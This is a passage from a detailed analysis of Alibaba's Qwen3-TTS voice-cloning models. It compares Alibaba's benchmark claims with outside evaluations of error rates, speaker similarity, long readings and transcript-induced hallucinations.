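The two developers may have had different standards. Mastrapasqua wanted to reproduce the Base model's output exactly, while Ronacher wanted an unusual narrator's voice that could be directed, and an approximate likeness is enough for that. Neither reports a score for how closely the directed voice resembles the original or how reliably it follows instructions.

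If the large file makes CustomVoice's weights identical to those of Base, then the model that followed the instructions in Mastrapasqua's test was in effect Base. Base may therefore have learned some ability to combine a cloned voice with instructions during training, although Mastrapasqua assumes it didn't and Alibaba's package offers no way to use it. Giving the unmodified Base model a recording and an instruction together would be a simple test.

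## How good is it by Alibaba's own tests?

In Alibaba's tests, the downloadable 1.7B models get few words wrong and copy voices closely. But some of the best scores in the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* come from the unreleased 25Hz models, and one headline claim is true only if you can pick a different Qwen model for each language.

### Cloning in Chinese and English

The first test uses a public set of recordings that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, compiled for its own speech model and described in *Seed-TTS* (2024). It has about 1,000 English items and 2,000 Mandarin ones, each with two recordings of the same person. Qwen3-TTS clones the voice from the first recording, which lasts 3 to 20 seconds, and uses it to say the words in the second. For Mandarin, the error rate counts characters instead of words.

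| System | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 1.25% | 2.14% |
| Seed-TTS | 1.12% | 2.25% |
| MiniMax-Speech | 0.83% | 1.65% |
| CosyVoice 3 | 0.71% | 1.45% |
| **Qwen 12Hz, 1.7B Base** | 0.77% | 1.24% |
| Qwen 12Hz, 0.6B Base | 0.92% | 1.32% |
| Qwen 25Hz, 1.7B Base (unreleased) | 1.10% | 1.49% |
| Qwen 25Hz, 0.6B Base (unreleased) | 1.18% | 1.64% |

The 1.7B Base has the lowest English error rate of the 14 systems Alibaba lists. In Chinese it comes second to CosyVoice 3, with only 6 more errors per 10,000 characters. In their introduction, Hu and colleagues claim the lowest error rate on this benchmark without limiting the claim to English. Alibaba Cloud was more careful in its announcement. It correctly claimed to beat MiniMax and Seed-TTS in both languages and left CosyVoice 3 out of that comparison.

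Alibaba used strong figures for its competitors. According to *CosyVoice 3* (2025), that model's scores of 0.71% and 1.45% come from the 1.5-billion-parameter version after reinforcement learning. Before it, the same version scored 1.12% and 2.21%. For MiniMax, Alibaba used the better of two published results. Alibaba doesn't say whether its own model cloned voices from the speaker embedding or from the recording with its transcript.

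The scores have held up well against newer models. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-Gen-Preview Technical Report* (2026), which Alibaba published in July, has a long table of results on the same test, and Qwen3-TTS still has the lowest error rate in both languages. However, it ranks first in Chinese only because the table leaves out the version of CosyVoice 3 with reinforcement learning.

The test also has a harder Chinese part, on which that stronger CosyVoice 3 model had an error rate of 5.66%. The technical report gives no result for this part. As the closest substitute, Xiang and colleagues, the Alibaba team behind the company's later hosted model, tested the released 1.7B Base on rare words, tongue twisters and technical terms. Its error rate was 11.24% in Chinese and 6.53% in English, compared with 7.42% and 7.37% for MiniMax's newer Speech 2.8. The Qwen model's accuracy on ordinary Chinese sentences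 therefore doesn't carry over to difficult ones.

### Ten languages against MiniMax and ElevenLabs

For the other languages, Alibaba used a test set from MiniMax, a Chinese company that sells speech synthesis. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) describes the set, which has 100 sentences per language, half in a man's cloned voice and half in a woman's. The table compares the released 1.7B Base with MiniMax's model and with Multilingual v2 from ElevenLabs, which also sells speech synthesis.

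| Language | WER: Qwen | MiniMax | ElevenLabs | Similarity: Qwen | MiniMax | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.93% | 2.25% | 16.03% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| English | 0.93% | 2.16% | 2.34% | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| German | 1.24% | 1.91% | 0.57% | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Italian | 0.95% | 1.54% | 1.74% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Portuguese | 1.53% | 1.88% | 1.33% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
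| Spanish | 1.13% | 1.03% | 1.08% | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Japanese | 3.82% | 3.52% | 10.65% | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Korean | 1.76% | 1.75% | 1.87% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| French | 2.86% | 4.10% | 5.22% | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Russian | 3.21% | 4.28% | 3.88% | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| **Average** | 1.83% | 2.44% | 4.47% | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Hu and colleagues write that Qwen3-TTS has the lowest error rate in six of the ten languages, "by a significant margin". The 1.7B Base has the lowest rate in Chinese, English, Italian, French and Russian. The sixth language is Korean, where the 1.7B Base, the smaller 0.6B Base and MiniMax are effectively tied. The 0.6B Base has the lowest Korean rate at 1.741%, and MiniMax scores 1.747%. That is a difference of one error in about 17,000 words, and the 100 test sentences contain far fewer words than that.

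The averages also need some care. ElevenLabs does very badly in Chinese and Japanese, and those two languages account for 60% of its total. Without them, the order of the two competitors changes:

| System | Average of ten languages | Average without Chinese and Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.7B Base | 1.83% | 1.70% |
| MiniMax | 2.44% | 2.33% |
| ElevenLabs | 4.47% | 2.25% |

Qwen still comes first, but its lead over ElevenLabs shrinks from 2.6 percentage points to about half a point. ElevenLabs was the better choice for German, with fewer than half as many errors as Qwen.

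The claim about speaker similarity is sound. The 1.7B Base beats both competitors in all ten languages, narrowly in Portuguese and by a wide margin in Italian and French. The other three Qwen models all score below MiniMax in Portuguese. The result comes from only two voices per language, so it could change with different speakers.

The smaller model performs closer to the larger one than one might expect. The 0.6B Base has the same average similarity (0.79) and scores higher in English, 0.83 to 0.78. Its average error rate is 2.39%, about the same as MiniMax's, and nearly half of the gap to the 1.7B model comes from Japanese, where its error rate is 6.40%. Hu and colleagues report "consistent gains" from the larger size. That is true of the Chinese and English test above, but on this test the smaller model makes fewer errors in English, German and Korean.

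Alibaba didn't run the competing systems itself. Its figures for them match those in MiniMax's May 2025 paper, so they were eight months old when Qwen3-TTS came out. In July 2026, Xiang and colleagues compared the released 1.7B Base with newer versions of the competing systems, MiniMax Speech 2.8 and ElevenLabs v3. They used CV3-Eval, a benchmark from the CosyVoice 3 developers that has 500 samples per language. Its reference recordings can contain background noise or long silences, which makes cloning harder.

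| Language | Qwen 1.7B Base | MiniMax 2.8 | ElevenLabs v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 3.09% | 3.42% | 4.46% |
| English | 3.67% | 3.45% | 3.61% |
| German | 3.31% | 3.30% | 3.64% |
| Italian | 4.01% | 3.67% | 4.68% |
| Portuguese | 2.71% | 1.86% | 2.33% |
| Spanish | 3.22% | 2.79% | 3.92% |
| Japanese | 6.48% | 6.29% | 5.71% |
| Korean | 5.64% | 7.49% | 5.46% |
| French | 9.05% | 8.74% | 9.31% |
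| Russian | 7.40% | 5.39% | 5.38% |
| **Average** | 4.86% | 4.64% | 4.85% |

The 1.7B Base now beats both competitors only in Chinese, and it comes last in English, Portuguese, Japanese and Russian. On average it is level with ElevenLabs and slightly behind MiniMax. Both the test and the competing models have changed, so these results show that Alibaba's January comparison is out of date, not that it was wrong. A near tie with two leading commercial services is still a strong result for a free model that runs on a gaming card.

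Xiang and colleagues also cloned voices from 894 noisy, echoing or telephone-like recordings. The 1.7B Base had an error rate of 2.0% to 2.9%, depending on the type of recording, compared with 0.8% to 1.3% for MiniMax. The two models preserved the voice about equally well.

### Cloning a voice into another language

In cross-lingual cloning, the reference recording is in one language and the new text in another. Alibaba tested this with a different part of CV3-Eval, which covers the 12 possible pairs of Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean. The technical report compares Qwen3-TTS only with CosyVoice 2 and 3. The last two columns come from Xiang and colleagues.

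| From → to | Qwen 1.7B Base | CosyVoice 3 | MiniMax 2.8 | ElevenLabs v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → Chinese | 4.77% | 5.09% | 9.96% | 7.15% |
| Japanese → Chinese | 3.43% | 3.05% | 6.07% | 6.17% |
| Korean → Chinese | 1.08% | 1.06% | 3.63% | 2.82% |
| Chinese → English | 2.77% | 2.98% | 3.59% | 4.86% |
| Japanese → English | 3.04% | 4.20% | 5.79% | 5.30% |
| Korean → English | 3.09% | 4.19% | 4.28% | 4.88% |
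| Chinese → Japanese | 8.40% | 7.08% | 30.7% | 10.7% |
| English → Japanese | 7.21% | 6.80% | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| Korean → Japanese | 3.67% | 3.93% | 6.39% | 6.00% |
| Chinese → Korean | 4.82% | 14.4% | 6.45% | 6.26% |
| English → Korean | 5.14% | 5.87% | 6.78% | 5.48% |
| Japanese → Korean | 5.59% | 7.92% | 11.3% | 8.01% |

The released model beats CosyVoice 3 in eight of the 12 language pairs, including all six with English or Korean as the target language. The Korean-to-Japanese win is doubtful because a smaller version of CosyVoice 3 scored 3.29%, better than Qwen's 3.67%.

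Hu and colleagues highlight the result from Chinese to Korean, where Qwen3-TTS makes about two-thirds fewer errors than CosyVoice 3. This mostly reflects a weakness of CosyVoice 3, since MiniMax and ElevenLabs both have error rates below 7% on that language pair. Including the pair raises CosyVoice 3's average error rate from 4.74% to 5.55%, but Qwen3-TTS's only from 4.38% to 4.42%.

The lead over the two commercial services is more impressive. The 1.7B Base beats both in every pair, although they match or beat it when the recording and the text are in the same language. All 12 of the Qwen3-TTS scores are identical to those in the January report, so Xiang and colleagues presumably copied them and ran only the competitors, which means this isn't quite a second test of the model. Small differences in how the two teams prepared the test could affect the narrower leads, but are unlikely to explain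 one as large as 8.40% against 30.7%.

Hu and colleagues also claim "reduced accent drift" in these tests, but they measured only errors in the transcripts. They don't report speaker similarity for cross-lingual cloning, so their results don't show whether a Chinese speaker still sounds like the same person in Korean.

### The built-in voice Aiden

To test the built-in voices, Alibaba compared the American voice Aiden with Ballad, a voice from OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio-Preview, on the same sentences in ten languages.

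| Language | CustomVoice 1.7B | CustomVoice 0.6B | GPT-4o-Audio-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.90% | 0.94% | 3.52% |
| English | 0.90% | 1.19% | 2.20% |
| German | 1.06% | 2.72% | 1.16% |
| Italian | 1.36% | 2.55% | 1.19% |
| Portuguese | 2.68% | 3.22% | 1.50% |
| Spanish | 1.33% | 1.15% | 4.00% |
| Japanese | 4.92% | 6.88% | 5.00% |
| Korean | 1.74% | 3.05% | 2.76% |
| French | 3.78% | 3.84% | 3.61% |
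| Russian | 4.73% | 5.81% | 5.25% |
| **Average** | 2.34% | 3.14% | 3.02% |

The larger released model wins in seven languages, as claimed, though its lead in Japanese is tiny. In the text, Hu and colleagues make that lead look much bigger by giving 3.88% for Qwen3-TTS, the score of an unreleased 25Hz model. The smaller released model wins only in Chinese, English and Spanish and is slightly worse than OpenAI's on average. Model size matters more for built-in voices than for cloning.

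Alibaba trained Aiden on recordings in one language. Hu and colleagues write that the voice works in all ten "without degradation in stability", but their figures suggest some degradation. The 1.7B Base model averages a 1.83% error rate on these sentences, compared with 2.34% for Aiden, and the increase is largest in Portuguese, Japanese and Russian. The comparison isn't exact, because the Base model cloned other voices, chosen separately for each language. Still, people who need Russian or Portuguese will probably get clearer speech from a cloned native speaker than from Aiden.

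The announcement also mixes the two branches of the family. Alibaba Cloud gives a score of 75.4% on InstructTTSEval, the instruction-following benchmark, for a model it calls "Qwen3-TTS-Instruct". The technical report lists six scores for each CustomVoice model, and their averages are:

25Hz: (83.1 + 75.0 + 63.0 + 79.0 + 82.8 + 69.3) ÷ 6 = 75.4

12Hz: (83.0 + 77.8 + 61.2 + 77.3 + 77.1 + 63.7) ÷ 6 = 73.4

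The announced score therefore matches the unreleased model, while the word error rates in the same paragraph belong to the released one. The difference is only 2 points, but a reader would assume that all the figures describe one model. Alibaba Cloud also claims that VoiceDesign beat MiniMax's voice design model on this benchmark, but the technical report has no score for that model.

### Long readings

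In a long text, one mistake can lead to repeated or missing passages later. Alibaba tested Aiden on an internal set of 100 Chinese and English texts of 200 to 2,000 words, and transcribed the audio with its own recogniser, Qwen3-ASR.

| System | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 25Hz, 1.7B CustomVoice (unreleased) | 1.52% | 1.23% |
| **Qwen 12Hz, 1.7B CustomVoice** | 2.36% | 2.81% |
| VibeVoice | 22.62% | 1.78% |
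| VoxCPM | 4.84% | 7.47% |
| Higgs-Audio-v2 | 5.51% | 6.92% |

The unreleased model makes the fewest errors in both languages. Among the downloadable models, Qwen's is clearly the best in Chinese but makes over 50% more errors than VibeVoice in English. Hu and colleagues suggest that the 25Hz tokens, which mainly encode the content of speech, help keep long readings stable.

The technical report's text and table give different figures for the 25Hz model. The text has 1.533% for Chinese and 1.571% for English, while the table has 1.517% and 1.225%. The gap in English is too large to be a rounding error, though the 25Hz model ranks first with either pair of figures.

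Alibaba also describes the test in two incompatible ways. In one, all the samples exceed ten minutes, and Alibaba Cloud similarly writes of "continuous 10-minute synthesis". The other includes texts of 200 words, which take only about 80 seconds to read. The error rates are therefore averages over short and long readings, and Alibaba doesn't break them down by length.

Xiang and colleagues do, for cloned voices and readings of up to about three minutes. The lengths below are averages for audio from their own model.

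| Text | Length | Errors, 1.7B Base |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, short | 116 seconds | 0.34% |
| Chinese, medium | 146 seconds | 1.89% |
| Chinese, long | 161 seconds | 5.79% |
| English, short | 86 seconds | 3.04% |
| English, medium | 115 seconds | 4.25% |
| English, long | 163 seconds | 6.57% |

In Chinese, the error rate is 17 times as high for the long texts as for the short ones, which are only 45 seconds shorter. A software setting may be part of the reason. *Evaluation Setup*, a documentation page hosted by Mintlify, lists a limit of 2,048 new tokens for Alibaba's tests. If each frame counts as one token, the audio stops after:

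2,048 ÷ 12.5 = 164 seconds

If Xiang and colleagues kept that limit, many of their longest readings would have been cut off, and the missing words would count as errors. The limit can't explain the increase in errors from short to medium texts, which should fit within it. Alibaba must have used a higher limit for its own long readings. Users who want more than about two and a half minutes of audio should check this setting first.

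### What word errors and similarity miss

A speech recogniser makes fewer errors on the 1.7B Base's speech than on the real recordings in the Seed-TTS test, 1.24% against 2.14% in English. This doesn't mean the model speaks better than people do, because real speakers have accents, mumble and use poor microphones, which makes their recordings harder to transcribe. The ByteDance team found that a lower error rate usually means more "standardized" speech, which can sound less natural and less like the speaker. Xiang and colleagues report the same trade-off and accepted a higher error rate of 1.54% for Alibaba's newer model to keep it expressive.

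Lower error rates don't always make speech duller. In tests by MiniMax's developers, their model made fewer errors and sounded more natural to listeners when it cloned from an embedding alone.

At this level, the recogniser's own mistakes matter too. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) found that the recogniser used for scoring missed 33% to 67% of very rare words even in human recordings. When every word was checked with two other types of recogniser, the apparent error rate of synthetic speech on very rare words in one collection fell from 10–13% to 3–5%. Differences of a few hundredths of a point, like the one between Qwen3-TTS and CosyVoice 3 in Chinese, are therefore too small to show which model speaks more accurately.

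Ordinary test sentences also leave out much of what real texts contain, such as prices, dates, abbreviations, codes and formulas. Xiang and colleagues tested 1,375 such cases and had Gemini 2.5 Pro check whether the model read them correctly. The 1.7B Base got 57.0% right in Chinese and 60.5% in English, but only 24.8% and 44.1% for formulas, units and symbols. For technical or financial texts, it is safer to write such expressions out in words first.

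The error rate also doesn't measure how closely a cloned voice matches the original. *RSE-TTS* (2026) describes a model with only 118 million parameters that has a word error rate of 1.33% on the English Seed-TTS recordings, almost as low as Qwen3-TTS's, though the scoring rules may differ slightly. Its speaker similarity is 0.55, while two real recordings of the same person score 0.73. Alibaba gives no similarity scores for Qwen3-TTS on this test, so its claim to lead in voice cloning there is based only on word errors.

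Similarity scores also miss some features of how a person speaks. Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, tried to predict features of a recording from seven kinds of speaker embedding. They could predict average pitch and voice quality well, but not speaking rate, the length of sounds or how much the pitch varied. A clone that matches the speaker's timbre can therefore get a high score even if its rhythm is wrong.

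Like Qwen3-TTS's own speaker encoder, these embeddings pick up things unrelated to the speaker. Carbonneau and colleagues split each person's recordings into a short half and a long half and tried to tell the halves apart by similarity. Since the speaker was the same, the error rate should have been 50%, the same as guessing, but it was between 30% and 39%. Background noise and changes in the balance of high and low frequencies had similar effects.

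A clone can score higher than the real person on similarity to a reference clip, partly because it imitates that clip closely, while people vary their style and surroundings from one recording to the next. On the Seed-TTS test in English, ByteDance's model scored 0.76, compared with 0.73 for a second recording of the real speaker. Qwen3-TTS's average of 0.79 across ten languages likewise indicates a close match to one clip.

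The choice of embedding network can reverse a ranking. Xiang and colleagues list English scores from two such networks for the open models VoxCPM2 and F5-TTS. VoxCPM2 leads 0.753 to 0.647 with WavLM, but F5-TTS leads 0.742 to 0.725 with ERes2Net.

Listening tests would cover much of what these measures miss. In the abstract, Hu and colleagues claim leading results on "diverse objective and subjective" benchmarks, but the technical report contains no listening test. The closest equivalent is InstructTTSEval, in which an AI model judges the speech. Other developers used human listeners. ByteDance had them compare its clones with real recordings, the CosyVoice 3 team had ten native speakers rate each of 200 sentences, and MiniMax entered its model in a public ranking based on blind comparisons. Alibaba describes the 1.7B model's speech as "human-like" but doesn't report that any listeners outside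 the development process agreed.

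## What did outside researchers find?

Outside tests largely confirm that Qwen3-TTS gets words right and copies voices closely when the reference recording is clean. They also found problems that Alibaba's tests didn't cover. The most serious is that a single mistake in the transcript of a short reference recording can make the model say things that aren't in the text it is supposed to read.

### Four kinds of speech

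Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, compared the 1.7B Base model with Chatterbox, XTTS-v2 and F5-TTS, three smaller open models. They used about an hour of English from each of four collections:

- LibriSpeech, clean audiobook readings;
- AMI, spontaneous meetings picked up by distant microphones;
- IEMOCAP, emotional dialogues between actors;
- ATCO2, air traffic control radio, which is noisy and full of jargon.

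Each model received the text of one recording and the voice from the next recording in the collection, so it couldn't copy the rhythm of the sentence it had to say. The researchers compared the clone with the real recording of that sentence. They started with 18 automatic measures, kept the 13 that best followed listeners' judgements of meeting recordings, and combined them into four scores from 0 to 100. The speaker score covers the sound of the voice, the prosody score covers mainly timing, the pitch score covers how high the voice is and how its pitch changes, and the intelligibility score covers word errors and sound quality.

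| System | Speaker | Prosody | Pitch | Intelligibility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS, in-context | 49.2 | 24.1 | 18.1 | 42.1 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-TTS, embedding | 43.5 | 31.9 | 18.4 | 43.5 | 34.3 |
| Chatterbox | 40.6 | 33.8 | 16.2 | 36.8 | 31.9 |
| XTTS-v2 | 37.2 | 26.0 | 12.0 | 37.6 | 28.2 |
| F5-TTS | 37.2 | 12.2 | 16.0 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

Qwen3-TTS leads on intelligibility and pitch. The average pitch of its in-context clones is within a few hertz of the real speakers' average for both men and women. But individual clones still differ in pitch from the speakers they copy, which helps explain why every system has a low pitch score.

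Qwen3-TTS is weakest on prosody, mostly when it uses in-context cloning. When it uses a speaker embedding instead, its prosody score is only 2 points below Chatterbox's. On emotional dialogue, it has the highest prosody score of the models tested.

The overall scores vary much more between collections than between systems:

| Recordings | Qwen3-TTS, in-context | Qwen3-TTS, embedding | Chatterbox | XTTS-v2 | F5-TTS |
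|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 49.8 | 47.9 | 51.9 | 47.4 | 20.0 |
| Meetings | 36.0 | 36.8 | 28.1 | 40.9 | 29.0 |
| Emotional dialogue | 28.0 | 30.3 | 27.4 | 12.9 | 17.0 |
| Air traffic control | 19.8 | 22.4 | 20.0 | 11.6 | 18.5 |

Qwen3-TTS ranks first on only two of the four collections. It has the best average because its performance never drops as sharply as XTTS-v2's does on emotional dialogue and radio.

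According to Baroudi and colleagues, the type of speech explains 63% of the variance in this table and the choice of system explains 15%. Most of that 15% is due to F5-TTS. Without that model, the type of speech explains 86% and the system only 3%. Someone choosing among the other models would therefore learn more from a short test on their own kind of recording than from the averages, and the researchers also advise such a test.

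Part of the difference between collections comes from the scoring method. A clone without the hiss of a radio channel gets a lower score because it differs from the original recording, even if the user would prefer the cleaner version.

The scale also needs explaining. For each measure, the researchers first calculate an agreement A between the clone and the real recording, from 0 to 1. They convert it with the formula below, average the results within each of the four groups, and apply the formula again:

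r = 1 − (1 − A)²

If every measure in a group has the same agreement, the final scores are:

| Agreement A | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34 |
| 0.2 | 59 |
| 0.8 | 99.8 |
| 0.9 | 99.99 |

The double conversion spreads out low scores and squeezes high ones together, so scores bunch as systems approach human quality. Baroudi and colleagues write that it prevents this bunching. Qwen3-TTS's overall score of 34 corresponds to an agreement of only about 0.1, though the researchers chose the tolerances that define agreement. The scores are useful for comparing systems, but not for judging how close any of them is to real speech.

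The scores are also a poor guide to which clones convince people. XTTS-v2 has the highest score on the meeting recordings but rarely fooled listeners, who found Qwen3-TTS's clones the hardest to tell from real speech. Across the five rows of the first table, the correlation between the overall score on meetings and success at fooling listeners was only 0.20.

### Which cloning route is better?

The two routes are almost level overall, at 33.4 for in-context cloning, which uses the recording and its transcript, and 34.3 for the embedding alone. They have different strengths:

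| Recordings | Speaker score, in-context | Speaker score, embedding | Prosody score, in-context | Prosody score, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 80.2 | 61.5 | 33.2 | 42.4 |
| Meetings | 52.2 | 43.6 | 15.7 | 23.7 |
| Emotional dialogue | 32.9 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 37.2 |
| Air traffic control | 31.6 | 34.4 | 21.5 | 24.1 |

In-context cloning copies the sound of a voice much better than the embedding does from audiobooks, and somewhat better from meetings. That advantage disappears when the reference recording is short or noisy. The embedding gives more realistic timing in all these cases.

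The timing result contradicts Alibaba's advice to use the recording and its transcript for better prosody. It is also surprising, because the embedding contains no information about how a person paces a sentence. A likely explanation is that in-context cloning continues the pace and melody of one particular clip, while the real speaker said the next sentence differently. If so, Alibaba's advice may still be right for users who want the new speech to sound like that clip, for instance to keep a narrator's mood consistent.

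Baroudi and colleagues recommend in-context cloning for clean recordings with a checked transcript of more than ten words. They recommend the embedding for short, noisy or untranscribed recordings, or where timing matters most. This advice is sensible, mainly because errors in the transcript cause problems for in-context cloning.

### One wrong word in the transcript

To test this, the researchers left the reference recording unchanged and either slightly altered one word in the middle of its transcript or replaced it with an unrelated word. Then they counted hallucinations, meaning repeated, skipped or invented words in the new speech.

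Checking thousands of clips by ear would have taken too long, so the researchers used software that flagged a clip if it lasted more than one second per word of text or more than 1.5 times as long as the real recording.

| Transcript | Clips flagged |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1.1% |
| One word slightly altered | 9.0% |
| One word replaced | 14.4% |

The damage depends on the length of the transcript. When the transcript had three words, replacing one caused 65% of clips to be flagged, and slightly altering one caused 33% to be flagged. With more than eight words, the rate for a replaced word fell below 20%. In the audiobook and meeting collections, where transcripts average 34 and 84 words, the rate stayed below 1.5%. On emotional dialogue, where they average 11 words, it rose from 0.8% to 21.2%.

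A transcript of the faulty clips helps explain the errors. In 7% of all clips, the model said the replacement word. The word was in the first third of the new speech in 97% of these cases, and was the first word in 57%. For example, if the recording contains "See you tomorrow", the transcript reads "See lemon tomorrow", and the new text is "The train leaves at nine", the clip might begin with "lemon".

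In-context cloning treats the transcript and the new text as one continuous text. "Lemon" is in that text but not in the reference speech, so the word is left over, and the model can first produce it at the start of the new speech. Baroudi and colleagues similarly attribute the error to the model's attention leaking back to the unexpected word. In a long transcript, the model can still use the many correct words to match text to sound.

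The flag overcounts hallucinations. Two of the researchers listened to 100 flagged clips from different systems and found real hallucinations in only 54. If the same share applies to clips with a replaced word, the 14.4% flagged rate falls to about 8%.

But the researchers also found hallucinations in 3 of 100 clips that the software had not flagged, and unflagged clips are far more common. In the main comparison, where transcripts were correct, the software flagged 4.1% of in-context clips. Applying both results from the listening check gives:

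(4.1% × 0.54) + (95.9% × 0.03) = 5.1%

The true rate could therefore be higher than the flagged one, contrary to what the paper concludes. Three clips are too few to settle this. The increase from 1.1% to 14.4% is much harder to dismiss, because the same rule produced both figures. (The paper doesn't explain why in-context cloning with correct transcripts has a rate of 4.1% in one test and 1.1% in the other.)

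In the main comparison, the embedding had a lower flagged rate than in-context cloning, 2.5% against 4.1%. XTTS-v2 was far worse, at 18.5%.

A mistake in the transcript does the most harm when the recording is short, and the three-second recordings Alibaba advertises contain only a few words. Many people will get the transcript from a speech recogniser, which may well get a name wrong. Correcting the transcript by hand, using a longer recording, or switching to the embedding would help.

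### A wider test of 18 models

*RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-TTS and 17 other open voice-cloning models. The benchmark has 14,370 items from 204 speakers and focuses on conditions that standard tests leave out, such as noisy reference recordings, unusual text and long passages. Like Baroudi and colleagues, Jin and Liao's team did not introduce their own speech model.

The table shows results under ordinary conditions for Qwen3-TTS and five of the others. The English column uses VCTK, a collection of short sentences in many accents. In the last two columns, the reference is in English and the text in Mandarin, or the reverse.

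| Model | English: similarity | WER | Mandarin: similarity | WER | Between the two: similarity | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 0.62 | 1% | 0.72 | 13% | 0.67 | 12% |
| CosyVoice 2 | 0.58 | 2% | 0.72 | 15% | 0.65 | 17% |
| IndexTTS | 0.57 | 3% | 0.72 | 39% | 0.67 | 21% |
| GLM-TTS | 0.57 | 2% | 0.69 | 35% | 0.66 | 30% |
| F5-TTS | 0.54 | 2% | 0.70 | 42% | 0.65 | 24% |
| VibeVoice | 0.44 | 6% | 0.56 | 23% | 0.53 | 13% |

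Qwen3-TTS is first or tied for first in every column. The Mandarin error rates are far above the 0.77% in Alibaba's test, partly because Jin and colleagues counted whole words rather than characters and used a different recogniser and different recordings. Only the comparison between models is informative here.

The average in the last column combines two very different results. Qwen3-TTS had an error rate of only 4% when reading Mandarin text from English references, the lowest of any model, but 20% when reading English text from Mandarin references, where IndexTTS and XTTS-v2 had 8%. The same 13 Mandarin speakers supplied the references in both languages. The 20% figure has an unusually large standard error of 11 points, which would fit the model failing badly on one of the 13 speakers and doing well on the rest. CosyVoice 2 shows the same pattern. Alibaba's own test of Chinese voices reading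 English gave an error rate of 2.77%, so this kind of failure is probably rare but severe.

**Accents.** VCTK has speakers with 12 English accents. Qwen3-TTS's error rate was between 1% and 3% for every accent, and its speaker similarity was between 0.59 and 0.71. The accents differed most clearly in mel-cepstral distortion, which measures how far the clone's sound spectrum is from that of a real recording of the same sentence. It was lowest for Canadian speakers (2.85) and highest for Indian speakers (4.24). The average across all the models was also lowest and highest for these two accents.

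None of the measures was a direct test of accent, so these results don't show that the model preserves accents. A clone that replaced an Indian accent with an American one could still have a low word error rate. Four of the accents also had only one speaker each.

**Long and unusual text.** Jin and colleagues had the models read scripts from fraudulent automated phone calls. Qwen3-TTS's error rate rose from 1% on ordinary sentences to 7% on the scripts, while XTTS-v2, F5-TTS and IndexTTS each had 5%. The scripts take about 27 seconds to read and the ordinary sentences take 3, so length may matter more than content. The average length of Qwen3-TTS's clips also varied more from speaker to speaker than any other model's, which suggests some clips continued after the text ended.

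A Gemini model rated how well the emotion in each model's speech matched the text. Qwen3-TTS scored 2.17 out of 3 on these scripts, higher than the other 17 models but below its own 2.96 on ordinary sentences.

Word errors rose for every model in the benchmark on texts that take up to four minutes to read. Most models also made more errors on passages full of dates, web addresses, scientific notation and stray formatting symbols. These results agree with Alibaba's later tests, in which Qwen3-TTS often misread formulas and made more errors as readings got longer.

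**Imperfect references.** For about half the models, background noise in the reference recording, such as traffic or a cafeteria, had little effect on word errors. A second person talking over the reference was worse, and every model's clones became less like the target speaker as the other voice got louder. When cloning a voice from a conversation, it helps to use a passage where only that person is speaking.

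Jin and colleagues also varied the length of the reference recording. Across the models, similarity rose quickly up to about 8 to 12 seconds and much more slowly after that. This is the best available evidence on the three-second claim, although it describes a general pattern rather than Qwen3-TTS in particular. Three seconds of audio is enough to clone a voice, but ten seconds will probably produce a noticeably better clone.

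The main disadvantage was speed. On an Nvidia A100 data-centre GPU, Qwen3-TTS took about two to three times as long to generate speech as the speech took to play, which is typical of the model without outside developers' optimisations.

### How does it compare with newer models?

Alibaba's successor to Qwen3-TTS, Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, uses one token per frame instead of 16 and generates the detailed sound with a flow-matching network. That network receives the language model's internal vectors, a speaker embedding and the reference recording.

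Xiang and colleagues trained the system in five stages:

1. They trained the language model and the flow-matching network separately.
2. They trained the two together, so that errors in the final sound could also correct the language model, and finished with a smaller set of clean, expressive recordings.
3. They improved the language model with reinforcement learning.
4. They trained the flow-matching network to produce clean speech from bad references, such as phone calls or recordings made with a hand over the microphone.
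5. They used reinforcement learning again, this time on the flow-matching network.

With only one token per frame, codebook size matters a great deal. In a test of the tokenizer, increasing the codebook from 6,561 to 59,049 entries lowered the error rate in Chinese from 2.59% to 1.23% and raised speaker similarity from 0.72 to 0.83.

The new model can also follow instructions in a cloned voice, which the downloadable Qwen3-TTS models don't officially support. It has 86 new tags for effects such as laughing or sighing at a particular point in the text, and covers 16 languages instead of ten.

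The table compares the two models using Xiang and colleagues' results. Averages over languages or language pairs give each the same weight.

| Test | Qwen3-TTS 1.7B Base | Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS |
|---|---|---|
| **Word or character errors** | | |
| Seed-TTS test, Chinese / English | 0.77% / 1.24% | 0.84% / 1.54% |
| Ten languages, average | 4.86% | 4.40% |
| Cloning into another language, average | 4.42% | 4.05% |
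| Long readings, Chinese / English | 2.84% / 4.81% | 2.22% / 5.00% |
| **Speaker similarity** | | |
| Difficult texts, Chinese / English | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Long readings, Chinese / English | 0.63 / 0.69 | 0.79 / 0.82 |
| Noisy references | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The newer model's clones match the original voice much more closely than Qwen3-TTS's do, but it isn't much more accurate. Qwen3-TTS makes fewer errors in four of the ten languages (Chinese, English, German and French).

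Some of that improvement may come from training the model on a measure similar to the one used to test it. Xiang and colleagues rewarded the model for speaker similarity, measured by a speaker-verification network, and then tested it with the same kind of network, ERes2Net. On the Seed-TTS recordings, their model has the highest similarity when measured with ERes2Net, but in Chinese it ranks only sixth when measured with another network, WavLM.

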